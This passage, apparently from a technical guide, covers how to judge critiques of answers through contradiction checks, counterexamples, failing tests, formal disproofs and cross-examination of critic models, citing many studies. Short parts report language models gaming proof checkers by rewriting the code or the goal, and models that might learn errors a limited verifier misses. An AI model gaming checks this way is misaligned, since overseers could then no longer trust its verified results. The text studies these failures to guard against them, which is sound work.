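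The control matters because this polynomial is famous, so a model may have learned that answer A is wrong and may label anything a critic says about it a contradiction. The control also catches a classifier whose labels depend only on the wording of the hypothesis. A similar test works for negation. "n = 40 does not give a prime" and "n = 40 gives a composite number" should get the same label against any claim, and if they don't, the word "not" is changing the label.

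Outside mathematics, whether two claims contradict each other often depends on background facts. Suppose an answer says that a bridge stayed closed throughout March, and the critic objects that the number 12 bus ran its usual route on 14 March. The two claims are neutral on their own, but they become a contradiction once the judge adds that the usual route crosses the bridge and that buses cannot cross while it is closed. Those facts belong in the background only if the answerer would accept them. A model that adds a disputed premise without stating it may give the right label but hide the weakest part of the argument, so it helps to ask the model to list every assumption it used.

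Here are the labels that four objections should get:

| Objection | Against answer A (every n from 0 upward) | Against answer B (n from 0 to 39) | Is the objection true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 40 gives 41² | Contradiction | Neutral | Yes |
| n = 39 gives 1601, which is divisible by 7 | Contradiction | Contradiction | No |
| No non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients gives a prime at every integer from 0 upward | Contradiction | Neutral | Yes |
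| The range is too short, since the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 45 | Neutral | Entailment | No |

The objection about n = 39 is false, because 1601 is prime, but it fully passes the check for bearing because it would refute both answers if it were true. A contradiction label means only that the objection and the claim cannot both be true, not which of them is false. An invented objection can score higher on this check than an honest one, because its author can make up exactly what the claim rules out.

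The theorem in the third row refutes answer A without identifying a value of n that fails. The only background needed is that n² + n + 41 is a non-constant polynomial with integer coefficients. The theorem implies that some value of n fails, but according to answer A, none does. Because the theorem doesn't specify which value fails, it is neutral towards answer B.

For this formula, the value at n = 0 is 41. Adding a multiple of 41 to n changes the value by a multiple of 41, so the values at n = 41, 82, 123 and so on are divisible by 41. The value at n = 41, for example, is 41 × 43. These values are also larger than 41, so none of them is prime. The same argument works for any such polynomial whose value at 0 is prime, and if that value is not prime, the polynomial already fails at 0. Negative values aren't prime either. Where the argument permits it, a formal proof of the claim's negation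 can replace the label.

The fourth row shows a complaint that supports the claim it attacks. If the formula gave primes up to 45, it would also give them up to 39. The critic may have read answer B as saying that the run ends at 39, but that is a different target claim and needs its own row.

The labels in common datasets are looser than these definitions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) gives an example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. The premise describes a soccer game with multiple males playing, the hypothesis is that some men are playing a sport, and the label is entailment. In strict logic the pair is neutral, because the males could be boys. The label reflects what a reader would normally conclude, which is reasonable for everyday language, but a classifier trained on such pairs may treat a likely conflict as a certain one.

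Two statements also have to use their words in the same sense to contradict each other. *LegalWiz* (2025), a paper on contradictions in legal documents, defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true under the same interpretation. "41 is not prime" contradicts answer B if "prime" has its ordinary meaning, but not if the critic means prime in the Gaussian integers. Including the definition of "prime" in the background makes the mismatch visible.

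### How well models detect contradictions

A current small model can detect conflicts between texts well when it is shown the texts and asked about conflict directly. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini finds conflicting evidence in five collections of questions and passages. The model found 90% of the conflicts, and 97% of the conflicts it reported were real. Results varied by collection. It missed 18% of the conflicts in one and reported conflicts in 14% of the conflict-free cases in another.

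Those figures depend on how common conflicts are. The model raised false alarms on just under 4% of conflict-free cases, and more than half of the test cases contained a conflict. Suppose a critic writes mostly true but immaterial complaints, so that only 10 of 100 objections contradict their target claims. At the same error rates, the model would find nine of the 10 and raise three or four false alarms, so only about 73% of its contradiction labels would be right.

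Models do much worse when finding the contradiction is a side task. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment with 380 inconsistent sets of statements about the relative positions of fictional places. The models had to work out how two of the places were related or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o pointed it out in 15% of the sets, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. Because every set was inconsistent, a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%, so the experiment measures recall but does not measure false alarms.

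Newer open models also struggle to detect contradictions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed contradictions early or late in chains of reasoning, and five open-weight models tuned to follow instructions detected none of them. Two larger models of the same type, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, failed almost completely. Models trained for reasoning did better, but even the larger ones were far from reliable. The paper attributes the failures to models trying to complete the chain instead of looking for inconsistency.

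The models and the tasks both differ, so the results do not isolate one cause. They are still a reason not to give a model the full answer and the full critique and rely on it to mention any mismatch. The judge should present one objection and one claim, and ask explicitly whether they contradict each other. *LegalWiz* raises a related problem with the older benchmarks, which consist of isolated sentence pairs and lack the complexity of real documents. A high score on those pairs is therefore little evidence that a model can find the relevant sentence in a forty-page contract. If the passage is quoted beforehand, the model does not have to find it.

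When a target claim has several parts, testing each part separately can produce false contradictions. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) split hypotheses from SNLI into single facts and had four small classifiers label each fact. Under the rules for combining the labels, the premise entails the hypothesis if it entails every fact, contradicts it if it contradicts at least one, and is otherwise neutral. Accuracy was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points lower than when the classifiers labelled the whole sentence. This average greatly understates the effect on hypotheses with several facts, because 89% of the hypotheses contained only one. On those with several, strict rules of this kind caught most of the real contradictions, but many of the contradictions they reported were false alarms. Each extra fact gives the classifier another chance to report a contradiction wrongly, and a single such error marks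 the whole hypothesis as contradicted.

Huang added up the probabilities that the classifier gave each label across the facts, so that one mistaken label no longer decided the result. With that method, training on single facts raised one small model's accuracy on three-fact hypotheses from 77% to 87%. Its accuracy on four-fact hypotheses fell from 88% to 72%, though there were only 25 of those. Adding up probabilities has a serious drawback for judging critiques, because a single false part makes a conjunction false, but the other parts can outweigh it in the total. It seems better to keep the strict rule and recheck any part that gets a contradiction label.

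The strict rule can also miss a contradiction. Suppose an answer says that the first die shows 3 and the second die shows 3, and the critic objects that the dice add up to 7. The objection is compatible with either statement alone, so a part-by-part check returns neutral twice. But together the statements imply a total of 6, which contradicts the objection. A judge who splits a claim should therefore test the whole claim as well.

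### Attack and support between arguments

Researchers in *argument mining*, the automatic analysis of arguments in text, instead label whether one statement attacks another, supports it or does neither. Attack is a much broader relation than contradiction. "Nuclear plants are expensive" attacks the claim that a country should build them, but a person can consistently accept both. Undercutting objections also count as attacks. A judge can therefore learn from an attack label which side the critic is on, but not whether the target claim would have to be false if the critique were true.

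Models also tend to find arguments where there are none. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on two collections. It reached 92% accuracy on debate-portal arguments, which were all either for or against a thesis, and 78% on sentences about controversial topics, which could be for, against or not an argument. The collections differ in other ways, so the third label may not explain the whole gap. Human annotators also disagreed about some of the sentences, so some of the model's apparent errors are debatable. But the most common mistake across models was to call a neutral sentence an argument, and Pietroń and colleagues suggest that models overinterpret the text because they are told to look for arguments.

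In *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), GPT-4 scored very low at predicting which arguments were related, possibly because it classified most pairs as related. Asking "Does this objection refute the answer?" may invite the same mistake. It is safer to offer "neutral" as an ordinary option and to include some objections known to be neutral.

Asking the question in several wordings helps somewhat. Pietroń and colleagues used four prompts and took the most common label, breaking ties by the model's stated certainty. Accuracy rose on average by 4.5 percentage points on the collection with three labels and by 2.8 on the other, though GPT-5.2 gained only 2.4 and 0.5. The models still had difficulty with implicit criticism and with matching an argument to a specific claim. Majority voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes with every wording.

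Surface wording misleads models here as well. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) compares two ways of labelling relations in debates. In the first, the model names the relation. The second also uses the probabilities the model assigns to the three labels, and accepts a relation only if its probability exceeds the other two combined. With the first method, 18% of the reported attacks were between arguments by the same author, compared with 7% with the second. These percentages aren't exact error rates, because debaters do sometimes undermine their own case, but they rarely do so that often. The same threshold would suit a judge of critiques who can see the model's probabilities. The judge would accept "contradiction" only when it is more probable than "neutral" and "entailment" combined.

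The neutral examples in such tests may also be too easy. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) describes a test that takes its neutral pairs from parts of the same document that annotators had not linked. Those parts share a topic, but nobody wrote them to look like attacks on each other. The neutral cases that fool a judge of critiques are like "n = 40 gives 41²" against answer B, a true statement about the same formula but about a case just outside the claim. Testing a classifier on such cases requires writing them, for example by taking real refutations and narrowing the claim until they no longer contradict it.

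Fine-tuning a model is an alternative to prompting one. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models now lead on the standard argument-mining collections, but that it is hard to trace why they assign a particular label. This is a drawback for a judge, who must be able to say which words in the objection conflict with which words in the claim.

### When to run the check

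A contradiction check is most useful for a long critique of an answer that makes explicit claims. If a critic raises thirty objections to a report, labelling them takes little effort and shows the judge where to look first. The check works best when the passage is short and the background fits in a few sentences. A person can usually judge a single objection to a single sentence faster than they can set up the prompt.

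The judge should use the label only to decide what to check next. If the label is contradiction, the judge should test whether the objection is true before upholding it. If the label is neutral, the judge should recheck the target claim, since the objection may attack the support for the answer or rely on background that the judge left out. If the judge then confirms that the claim could be true even if the objection is, the objection should be rejected as irrelevant. At the 90% recall that GPT-5.4-mini achieved, discarding every objection labelled neutral would lose one real contradiction in ten, and each of those might have been the only refutation of a wrong answer. If the label changes with the order of the texts or with harmless rewording, the judge should settle the matter by hand or record it as unresolved.

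The check works poorly for some claims. One counterexample is neutral towards "most values below 100 are prime", but fifty-one would contradict it, so the judge has to count. In legal and medical cases, the background itself is often disputed, so the label depends on whose version the judge uses. A model that grades the whole critique can take more of that context into account, but it has to judge both whether the critique is true and whether it bears on the answer at the same time, which makes its mistakes harder to locate.

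## Checking counterexamples, failing tests and formal disproofs

A contradiction label tells the judge which objections would matter if they were true. To find out whether one of them is true, the judge should look first for a witness. Some witnesses take seconds to check, like the single multiplication behind "n = 40 gives 1681 = 41²". Others have many parts, any of which can be wrong, so the judge should do three things every time:

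1. Confirm that the witness meets every assumption of the claim.
2. Work out from the witness alone what the claim predicts and what really happens, ignoring any figures the critic supplies.
3. Compare the claim just tested with the original wording, including words such as "every" and "some".

### A counterexample worked through

Akhtar (2026), in *CLAIMSCOPE*, tested a language model on 72 short mathematical claims, 39 of them false. One of the false claims concerns a sequence in which each value is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number ρ, plus an input u:

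xₖ₊₁ = ρxₖ + uₖ

The claim is that, when all the inputs are equal, the value after T steps is

ρᵀx₀ + Σ ρᵀ⁻ᵏuₖ, with k running from 0 to T − 1.

The witness is ρ = 2, x₀ = 1, T = 2 and the inputs 1 and 1. It meets the assumptions, since the inputs are equal and there is one for each step. Running the sequence gives

x₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3

x₂ = 2 × 3 + 1 = 7

while the formula gives

2² × 1 + 2² × 1 + 2¹ × 1 = 4 + 4 + 2 = 10.

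The claim covers every T, so this one mismatch refutes it. The formula multiplies each input by ρ one time too many. The last input arrives after the last multiplication and should count as 1, but the formula counts it as 2. With the exponent T − 1 − k, the formula gives the correct value, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

The model's first draft of this witness set T = 2 but gave only one input, and Akhtar's checker rejected it because two steps need two inputs. The model then added the second input. Changing T to 1 would also have worked, because the sequence then gives 3 and the formula gives 4. The claim was false even though the first draft was not a valid witness.

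Akhtar's checker reads only the numbers that define the case and ignores any results the critic reports for it. A critic therefore can't succeed by misreporting the formula's value, and its arithmetic mistakes don't invalidate a good counterexample. The checker uses exact fractions where it can. Where it has to use decimals, it treats very small differences as agreement, because rounding could have caused them.

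Another of Akhtar's claims shows why the wording needs its own check. The claim is that converting the stored data of one optimiser (a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training) in a certain way makes its complete update match another optimiser's. In the counterexample, the part of the update driven by the training signal is 0.1 for both. But the optimisers also shrink the parameter slightly at each step, by different amounts, so its new value is 0.8999 under one and 0.89 under the other. This refutes the claim about the complete update, but not the weaker claim that the part driven by the training signal is the same. A critic who uses "the update" and "the step" interchangeably can make the counterexample appear to refute both.

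### Which counterexamples to admit

Sra's collection of machine-found counterexamples has a short entry test that a judge can borrow. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* admits a counterexample only if:

- the refuted statement appeared in public before anyone looked for the counterexample;
- the original hypotheses and quantifiers are intact;
- other people can verify the refutation independently, for example by exact arithmetic, an analytic calculation, a proof assistant or an interval certificate.

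An interval certificate is for numbers that a computer can't calculate exactly. The computer produces a range that is guaranteed to contain the true value, and the refutation holds if the whole range lies on the wrong side of the conjectured bound.

The public-appearance rule is meant to exclude statements that someone invented in order to refute them. It has no bearing on whether the counterexample is correct. When judging critiques, a useful counterpart is to copy out the target claim before reading the critique, because a judge who reads the critique first may write down the critic's version of the claim.

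The hypotheses often take the most work to check. For the polynomial with the coefficient of −2,972, one line of integer arithmetic confirms the coefficient, but confirming that the polynomial belongs to the class the problem is about requires checking that 25 determinants are all positive. A critic naturally puts the striking number first, and a judge who is short of time may check only that. The claimed disproof of the Connes conjecture reportedly failed because one of its hypotheses was not met.

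The third criterion requires only that independent verification be possible, not that it has happened. The entries on the Borcea–Brändén problems list Sra as both the person who formalised the result and the person who audited it. One entry also credits Claude Opus 5 with a bug fix eleven days after GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample. The published code lets other people repeat the checks, which matters more for a counterexample than who did them first.

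### When the critic's counterexample fails

Akhtar's experiment also gives some idea of what to conclude when a critic's counterexample turns out to be wrong. The critic was a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It gave a verdict on each claim and was supposed to supply a counterexample if it called the claim false. It then revised its draft under several conditions, including one in which it received the checker's report on its counterexample and another in which it received only a general warning that the counterexample might be wrong.

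The first drafts contained valid counterexamples to 15 of the 39 false claims. The checker's reports raised this to 23, and the general warning left it at 15. Akhtar found a much simpler explanation for the increase than better reasoning. Many drafts had the fault described above, a T that didn't match the number of inputs. Akhtar set T to the number of inputs wherever the two differed in the first drafts, and this fixed rule also produced 23 valid counterexamples, without calling the model again.

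The model got 46 of 72 verdicts right both before and after the checker's reports, and no readable revision changed its verdict. Its drafts had labeled all 39 false claims false, but also 26 of the 33 true ones. The model kept labeling a claim false even after the checker reported that its counterexample to that claim had failed.

The results for the first drafts were as follows:

| Checker's result | True claims | False claims |
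|---|---|---|
| Counterexample verified | 0 | 15 |
| Rejected: T did not match the number of inputs | 12 | 9 |
| Rejected: the case does not refute the claim | 14 | 15 |
| No counterexample to check | 7 | 0 |

Of the 65 claims that the model called false, 26 (40%) were true. The checker rejected the model's counterexamples to 50 of the 65, and 26 of those 50 claims (52%) were true. A rejected counterexample is therefore only slight evidence that the claim is true, at least with a critic this weak, whereas a verified one proves the claim false.

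This makes it easy to protect correct answers from a bad critic. A judge who trusted the model's verdicts would have rejected 26 true claims, while one who upheld only verified counterexamples and recorded the rest as unresolved would have rejected none and, after the revisions, still caught 23 of the 39 false claims. These rates depend on one small model and a set of artificial claims, and a stronger critic would probably leave far fewer cases unresolved.

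Akhtar's overall score is less informative. It gives credit for a correct verdict with the right supporting fields, and true claims need no evidence. A program that calls every claim true scores 33 out of 72, while the model with the checker's reports scores 25. An audit that scores only complete answers can therefore favour a critic that never objects.

### Failing tests

The evidence against a piece of code is usually a failing test, which consists of an input, an expected result and the result the code reportedly gave. Any of these can be wrong.

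Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, describes a program that was labelled "buggy" because it failed a test with an invalid input. The task was to sort an array of non-negative integers, but the test array contained a negative number. Even if the program mishandles negative numbers, it met the task description, so the failed test doesn't refute the claim that it does the task.

In another of Lahiri's cases, a program was supposed to return the largest element of a list but returned that element plus 1. To check it, a language model had to write its own definition of "largest element". The model copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, so the definition matched the program and the check missed the bug. An expected result is useful only if it comes from somewhere other than the code under test, such as the documentation or a calculation by hand.

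A crash may come from the test itself. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes small programs meant to reproduce suspected bugs. The system, BMC-Agent, counts a crash only if it happens during or after the call to the function being checked, since the model's setup code may crash first.

### Real traces that no caller can produce

BMC-Agent gets its suspected bugs from a *bounded model checker*, a tool that checks every execution of a program up to a set number of steps and returns a trace of any execution that breaks a rule. A trace can be correct in every detail and still be a *spurious witness*, because nothing in the actual program would ever trigger it.

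Sun, Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are available. The model checker examines the function alone, supplies a shorter stretch of memory, and correctly reports a read past the end. But in the program, every caller checks the length first. The model checker's trace therefore refutes the claim that the function is safe on any input, but not the claim that the program's own calls are safe. If outside code can call the function directly, the danger may be real, so the judge needs to know which claim the code's author was making.

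BMC-Agent puts each trace through four checks:

1. The model checker had used simplified stand-ins for the other functions that the suspect function calls. BMC-Agent puts the real ones back and sees whether the failure remains.
2. It works upward through the callers and asks whether each could supply the inputs in the trace.
3. It compiles and runs a program that tries to trigger the failure from the top of the chain.
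4. It asks whether the situation could arise in the deployed system, partly by fixed rules and partly by asking a language model.

The second check tests each link between caller and function separately, so a chain can pass even if no single run could go through all of it. When the third check succeeds, it rules out that problem.

The model checker produced 3,670 raw traces on 600 functions of VibeOS, an operating system written with a lot of help from language models. After merging duplicates and filtering, BMC-Agent reported 43 candidate bugs, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them by reading the source code. They did not count reports that needed extra assumptions about the environment, so a few of the other 22 may be real in some setting. By the researchers' reading, only about half of the model checker's traces that passed several automatic checks showed real bugs.

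The opposite danger is explaining away a genuine counterexample. Any trace disappears if a new condition on the claim excludes it. BMC-Agent adds such conditions, for example that the caller must supply four readable bytes, but it first uses the model checker to test whether the observed callers already satisfy them. It rejected 95 proposed conditions in 611 rounds of revision.

Suppose answer A claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n, and a critique objects that n = 40 gives 41². If the author replies, "I obviously meant n below 40", the new condition turns answer A into a different answer, B. The judge should uphold the objection to answer A and assess answer B separately. The reply would succeed only if the question or the original answer had already included the condition.

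### Proving that a claim is false

Some false claims have no counterexample for a judge to check. One is the claim that n² + n + 41 is even for some integer n ≥ 0. No single value of n refutes it, because an odd result for one value doesn't rule out an even result for another. A short proof does refute it. One of any two consecutive integers is even, so n² + n = n(n + 1) is always even, and adding 41 makes it odd.

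A proof like this can serve as a witness if the judge can check it more easily than find it. Proof assistants such as Lean make that possible for long proofs, because a small trusted program checks every step. The critic has to prove the exact negation of the target claim:

- The negation of "every x in D has property P" is "some x in D lacks property P".
- The negation of "some x in D has property P" is "every x in D lacks property P".

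The range of cases, D, must stay the same. Proving that some value of n makes the formula odd, for example, would not refute the claim that some value makes it even.

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) builds these rules into a system of language models that write Lean proofs. When one of the models flags the statement it is trying to prove as possibly false, the system tries in parallel to prove the negation and to construct an example that satisfies every hypothesis but not the conclusion. Either counts only if Lean accepts it with the original definitions and assumptions unchanged. If both attempts fail, the system reports the flag as unverified. A model may also report that a needed fact is missing from the assumptions. The system then tries to derive that fact, and if it succeeds, it rejects the report and continues the proof.

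With Claude Opus 5 as the underlying model, the system disproved 22 statements in five published collections of problems, including 6 of 100 algebra problems and 11 of 600 statements from software verification. Two more came from PutnamBench, a set of Putnam mathematics competition problems translated into Lean. Those two were more likely caused by mistakes in the translation than by mistakes in the competition problems. A formal disproof refutes only the formal statement, so the judge still has to check that this statement means the same as the original claim.

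### A failed proof and an empty proof

A critic may also argue that an answer must be wrong because a proof checker could not verify it. Lahiri rejects this inference because the checker may have failed to find a proof that exists. His example is a function that should add 1 to every number in a non-empty list and return the average, which should equal the original average plus 1. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, confirmed the correct version only after someone supplied two intermediate results, so a critic who relied on an earlier failed proof would have rejected a correct program.

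The buggy version adds 1 to the total once instead of once for each number. On the list [0, 0] it returns (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, but the correct result is 1. A list with one number would not expose the bug, because adding 1 once would then be correct. To refute the program, Lahiri leaves it unchanged, adds the assumption that the list is [0, 0], and has Dafny prove that the result breaks the requirement.

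Write P(x) for "x is an allowed input", W(x) for "x fits the witness" and S(x) for "the program gives the required result on x". The answer claims that S(x) holds for every x with P(x). Dafny proves that

for every x, if P(x) and W(x), then not S(x).

This refutes the answer only if at least one x satisfies both P and W. Suppose the critic had chosen the empty list as its witness. The allowed lists are all non-empty, so no list satisfies both conditions, and the statement is true only because it covers no cases. In the same way, "every n that is both above 40 and below 40 gives a composite number" is true but refutes nothing. A proof checker accepts such an *empty proof* because it contains no mistake.

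Lahiri's system has several guards against this:

- It checks that the assumptions do not contradict each other.
- It replaces the conclusion with "false" and runs the verifier again. If the proof still goes through, no run of the program reaches the end under those assumptions, so the first proof was empty.
- It checks that the conclusion is exactly the negated requirement, with nothing added.
- It fixes the translated program and the conditions on its inputs before the search for a proof begins, and rejects any later change to them.

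BMC-Agent has a similar safeguard. If the model checker reports success but has checked no conditions, the system records the result as inconclusive.

The rule against later changes matters a great deal with language models. When Lahiri let a model freely write and prove a Dafny version of each program, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In most of the bad proofs the model had rewritten the code, and in many of the others it had restated the goal. A critic rewarded for proving answers wrong would have the same incentive to change an answer until it could disprove it.

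### How well formal disproofs work

Lahiri tested the guarded system on 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing the translation and the search for proofs. The system refuted 47 of the buggy programs and 6 of the correct ones. A language model that only gave its opinion rejected 101 of the buggy programs but also 56 of the correct ones. Demanding a proof cut false rejections by almost 90%, but it also meant missing more than half of the buggy programs. This tradeoff is good only if the judge records the missed cases as unresolved rather than as passed.

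All six mistaken refutations came from real Python runs that break the requirement as written. In one, the function converts a number to binary and puts "db" at each end. Given −3, it returns "dbb11db", which has an extra "b" before the digits. The task's description didn't exclude negative numbers, but Lahiri assumes that its author did not mean to include them. A proof checker can't catch this kind of mistake because it uses only the assumptions written down for it. If the intended range is unclear, the judge should uphold the objection under the literal requirement and leave it unresolved under the intended one.

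The translation matters as much as the proof. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same guards, the system refuted 34 buggy programs and 17 correct ones, so a third of its machine-checked refutations were wrong.

Attempting a formal proof can still reveal counterexamples that tests miss. Li and colleagues describe a task that called for push–relabel, a standard algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network. The specification treated a connection listed twice differently from the textbook definition. Two models wrote the textbook algorithm, and it passed every test. A model produced a network on which the code violated the specification only after the system had failed to prove the code correct. The system, using Claude Opus 5, then repaired the code and proved the new version correct. The counterexample refuted the claim that the original code met this specification,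 but it was not evidence against the textbook algorithm, which solves a slightly different problem.

### A contest that requires witnesses

Marro and colleagues use witnesses to define a standard for complete answers. In their contest, every critique must include a witness that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, whether the critique claims incorrectness, obscurity or ill-posedness. An answer is *critique-resilient* if no claim of incorrectness or obscurity against it has been upheld, so it can lose that label if a stronger critic later makes such a claim successfully.

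The contest used eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had to write and answer one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and a question counted only if its answer survived criticism from the other models. The model that wrote the question then accepted or criticised each of the other seven models' answers. After an optional exchange between the critic and the answerer, the models not involved voted on each criticism. Unanimous votes were final, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided the remaining cases. The human labelling took about 90 hours.

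Most of the instructions to the judges fit the two-part standard. Judges reject a critique that finds only notation errors or that misdiagnoses a faulty answer, such as by calling a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case. But the instructions also tell judges to treat a critique as confirmed if the answerer concedes, so a critique that only appears to refute the answer can pass.

### Agreement on claims and agreement on rankings

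Marro and colleagues report that even the weak models consistently agreed with the human adjudicators. If so, a judge could check witnesses against answers it could never have written. The evidence for these two findings differs.

The most striking figures are correlations between two rankings of the eight models as answerers. Marro and colleagues based one ranking on human decisions and the other on the decisions of a model that replaced the human judges. The correlations range from 0.98 to 1 on one measure and from 0.93 to 1 on another. Swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of eight gives 0.976 and 0.929, the lowest values in their results, so every replacement judge produced either the same order as people did or an order with one such swap.

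A ranking can stay the same even if many individual decisions change, because mistakes that affect all the models about equally cancel out. People also made only 61 decisions in the main experiment, while the ranking used 1,897 results. If the models replaced people only on those 61, the order could hardly have changed. These correlations therefore give very little evidence about whether a particular critique is right.

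Agreement on single claims is the relevant measure, but it was easy to score well on because the panels upheld most claims. They upheld 566 claims about answers, rejected 10, and passed 44 on to people. A judge who upheld every claim without reading it would have matched 98% of the unanimous decisions.

Marro and colleagues also used the much stronger GPT-5.4 as a substitute for ground truth. It agreed with GPT-3.5's verdicts on 95% of critiques, although GPT-3.5 had answered only 16% of the questions correctly. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. But the 95% agreement and GPT-3.5's F1 of 0.976 together imply that both models found no error in at most about 3% of the sample, so GPT-3.5 had almost no opportunity to show that it could recognise an unsound objection.

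One published example suggests GPT-3.5 sometimes can't follow even a simple critique. An answer had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator, the critic pointed this out, and the answerer admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 still voted for the answerer, with a confidence of 4 out of 5, although its own explanation described the critique as valid.

### Claims that have no witness

Relying on witnesses has a limit, which Marro and colleagues accept: witnesses aren't available in many subjects. Their method is meant for subjects in which a wrong answer contains some fault that a verifier can confirm from a short excerpt. They say the exceptions include subjective evaluation and claims that something exists when there is no method for producing it. They consider it an open question whether the approach can work for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis.

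More claims have witnesses than it first appears. A proof can serve as the witness where no single counterexample exists, as with the claim about even values. In theoretical work on debate between models, a limited verifier can settle disputes about problems it could not solve itself. An essay on policy usually contains many statements that a judge can check one at a time, such as quotations, dates and sums.

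The statements that can be checked this way may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a report recommends a cap on rents. One critic shows, with a copy of the statute, that the report gives the wrong year for an earlier law. Another objects that the report underestimates how many homes builders would decide not to build. The first objection is proved but doesn't affect the recommendation. The second could undermine it, but no document or calculation can settle what builders would do. A judge who upholds only objections that come with proof will correct the date and keep the recommendation. If a developer trains critics on that judge's decisions, they will learn to look for errors they can prove, such as wrong dates.

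For such subjects the judge should still ask for a witness, because many objections have one. If there is none, the judge should leave the objection unresolved and note what evidence would count for or against it. Marro and colleagues warn that even where witnesses are common, models could learn to make errors that a limited verifier fails to detect, and answers with those errors would pass every check of this kind.

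## Questioning the critic and altering the answer

When an objection has no witness, the judge can still find out what it depends on by questioning the critic, or by altering the answer and checking whether the objection changes with it. Neither method proves an objection true, but both can show that an objection has little to do with the answer. A good question sometimes also yields a witness.

In an invented example, an answer reports a trial in which researchers picked ten of twenty schools at random to use a reading programme, and then tested 2,000 pupils. The answer concludes from the trial that the programme works, because the gain exceeds the margin of error, but it calculates that margin as if the pupils were 2,000 separate results. The critic objects that pupils at the same school share teachers and tend to do well or badly together, so the true margin is larger. A judge who knows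 little statistics can't tell whether the objection identifies a serious fault or is a stock complaint.

### Three questions for the critic

When asked exactly where the error is, the critic should quote from the answer, in this case the sentence that gives the margin. If it only repeats that the statistics are weak, the objection is still too vague to check.

Asking the critic "What should stand there instead?" makes it commit to a claim of its own, which may be easier to check than the complaint. Tanveer describes a reviewer model that assessed a puzzle about how many bishops fit on a chessboard with at most three on any diagonal. The reviewer offered a formula that gives 42 but didn't justify it. A judge can reject 42 without knowing that the reference answer is 38. The board has 15 diagonals in each direction. The four shortest hold at most 1, 1, 2 and 2 bishops, and the other 11 hold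 at most three each, so the total can't exceed 39.

When a witness is missing, the most useful question to ask the critic is often "What observation would make you withdraw the objection?" In the reading trial, a good reply would be "I would withdraw it if the average scores of schools in the same group differed no more than chance differences between pupils would produce." The judge can then ask for the twenty averages. A reply of "Nothing would" suggests that the critic isn't relying on any fact about this trial, although the same reply would be fair if the objection were that 1681 = 41².

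### Cross-examination between models

A second model can ask the questions. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed the idea from courts, where lawyers question witnesses to draw out contradictions. An *examiner* model receives a factual claim from an *examinee* model and works in three stages:

1. It writes questions about the claim, and the examinee answers them.
2. It reads the replies and asks follow-up questions, up to a fixed limit.
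3. It declares the claim correct or incorrect.

In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee replied "Hymenaeus", and the examiner rejected the claim.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on four collections of factual questions. With ChatGPT as both the examiner and the model being examined, and a majority vote over three examinations, the examiner caught 76 to 84% of the false claims, and 82 to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Specific questions worked much better than asking the model whether it was sure, which caught only 18 to 36%. When ChatGPT correctly detected a false claim, it had usually asked about something that had to be true if the claim was. For instance, to test a claim that Ben Affleck directed a certain film, the examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films.

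Cohen and colleagues also credit the follow-up questions, because performance fell when they removed them. But they compared the version without follow-ups with the majority vote over three examinations. Compared with a single full examination, dropping the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 by at most 4 points, while going from one examination to three raised it by 4 to 10 points. Starting again with different follow-up questions seems to have helped more than extending one conversation.

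To apply the method to a critique, the judge treats the critic as the examinee and its objection as the claim. The percentages may not hold for critiques, since the models date from 2023 and the claims were short facts. When the examiner reached no clear verdict, which happened for 9 to 15% of claims, Cohen and colleagues counted the claim as rejected. A judge of critiques should instead record the objection as unresolved.

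Consistent replies don't make an objection true. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. These replies agree with each other because both describe a cube. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. In a sample of the examinations, Cohen and colleagues found wrong replies like these in about 80% of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim.

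### Separate copies of the critic

In a single conversation, a model can fit its later replies to its earlier ones, but separate copies can't see each other's replies. Suppose a critic objects to answer B, which covers n = 0 to 39, that "the formula fails within the first forty values." The judge gives the objection to two fresh copies of the critic, asking one which value fails and the other to list the first forty values. If they reply "40" and "0 to 39", the objection fails, because it is true only if "the first forty values" includes n = 40 and applies to answer B only if the phrase stops at 39. In one conversation, the critic could have chosen whichever meaning suited the question.

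Researchers who study debate between models use the same idea. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines cross-examination as questioning independent copies that can't communicate, and notes that removing the earlier messages from a model's context is enough to create such a copy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a debater penalised for contradicting an earlier answer no longer gains by changing its answers to suit the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a version in which one side commits to a claim at every step, and the cross-examiner must either accept it or stop and contest that step. These results concern idealised debaters, but the practical advice is easy to follow.

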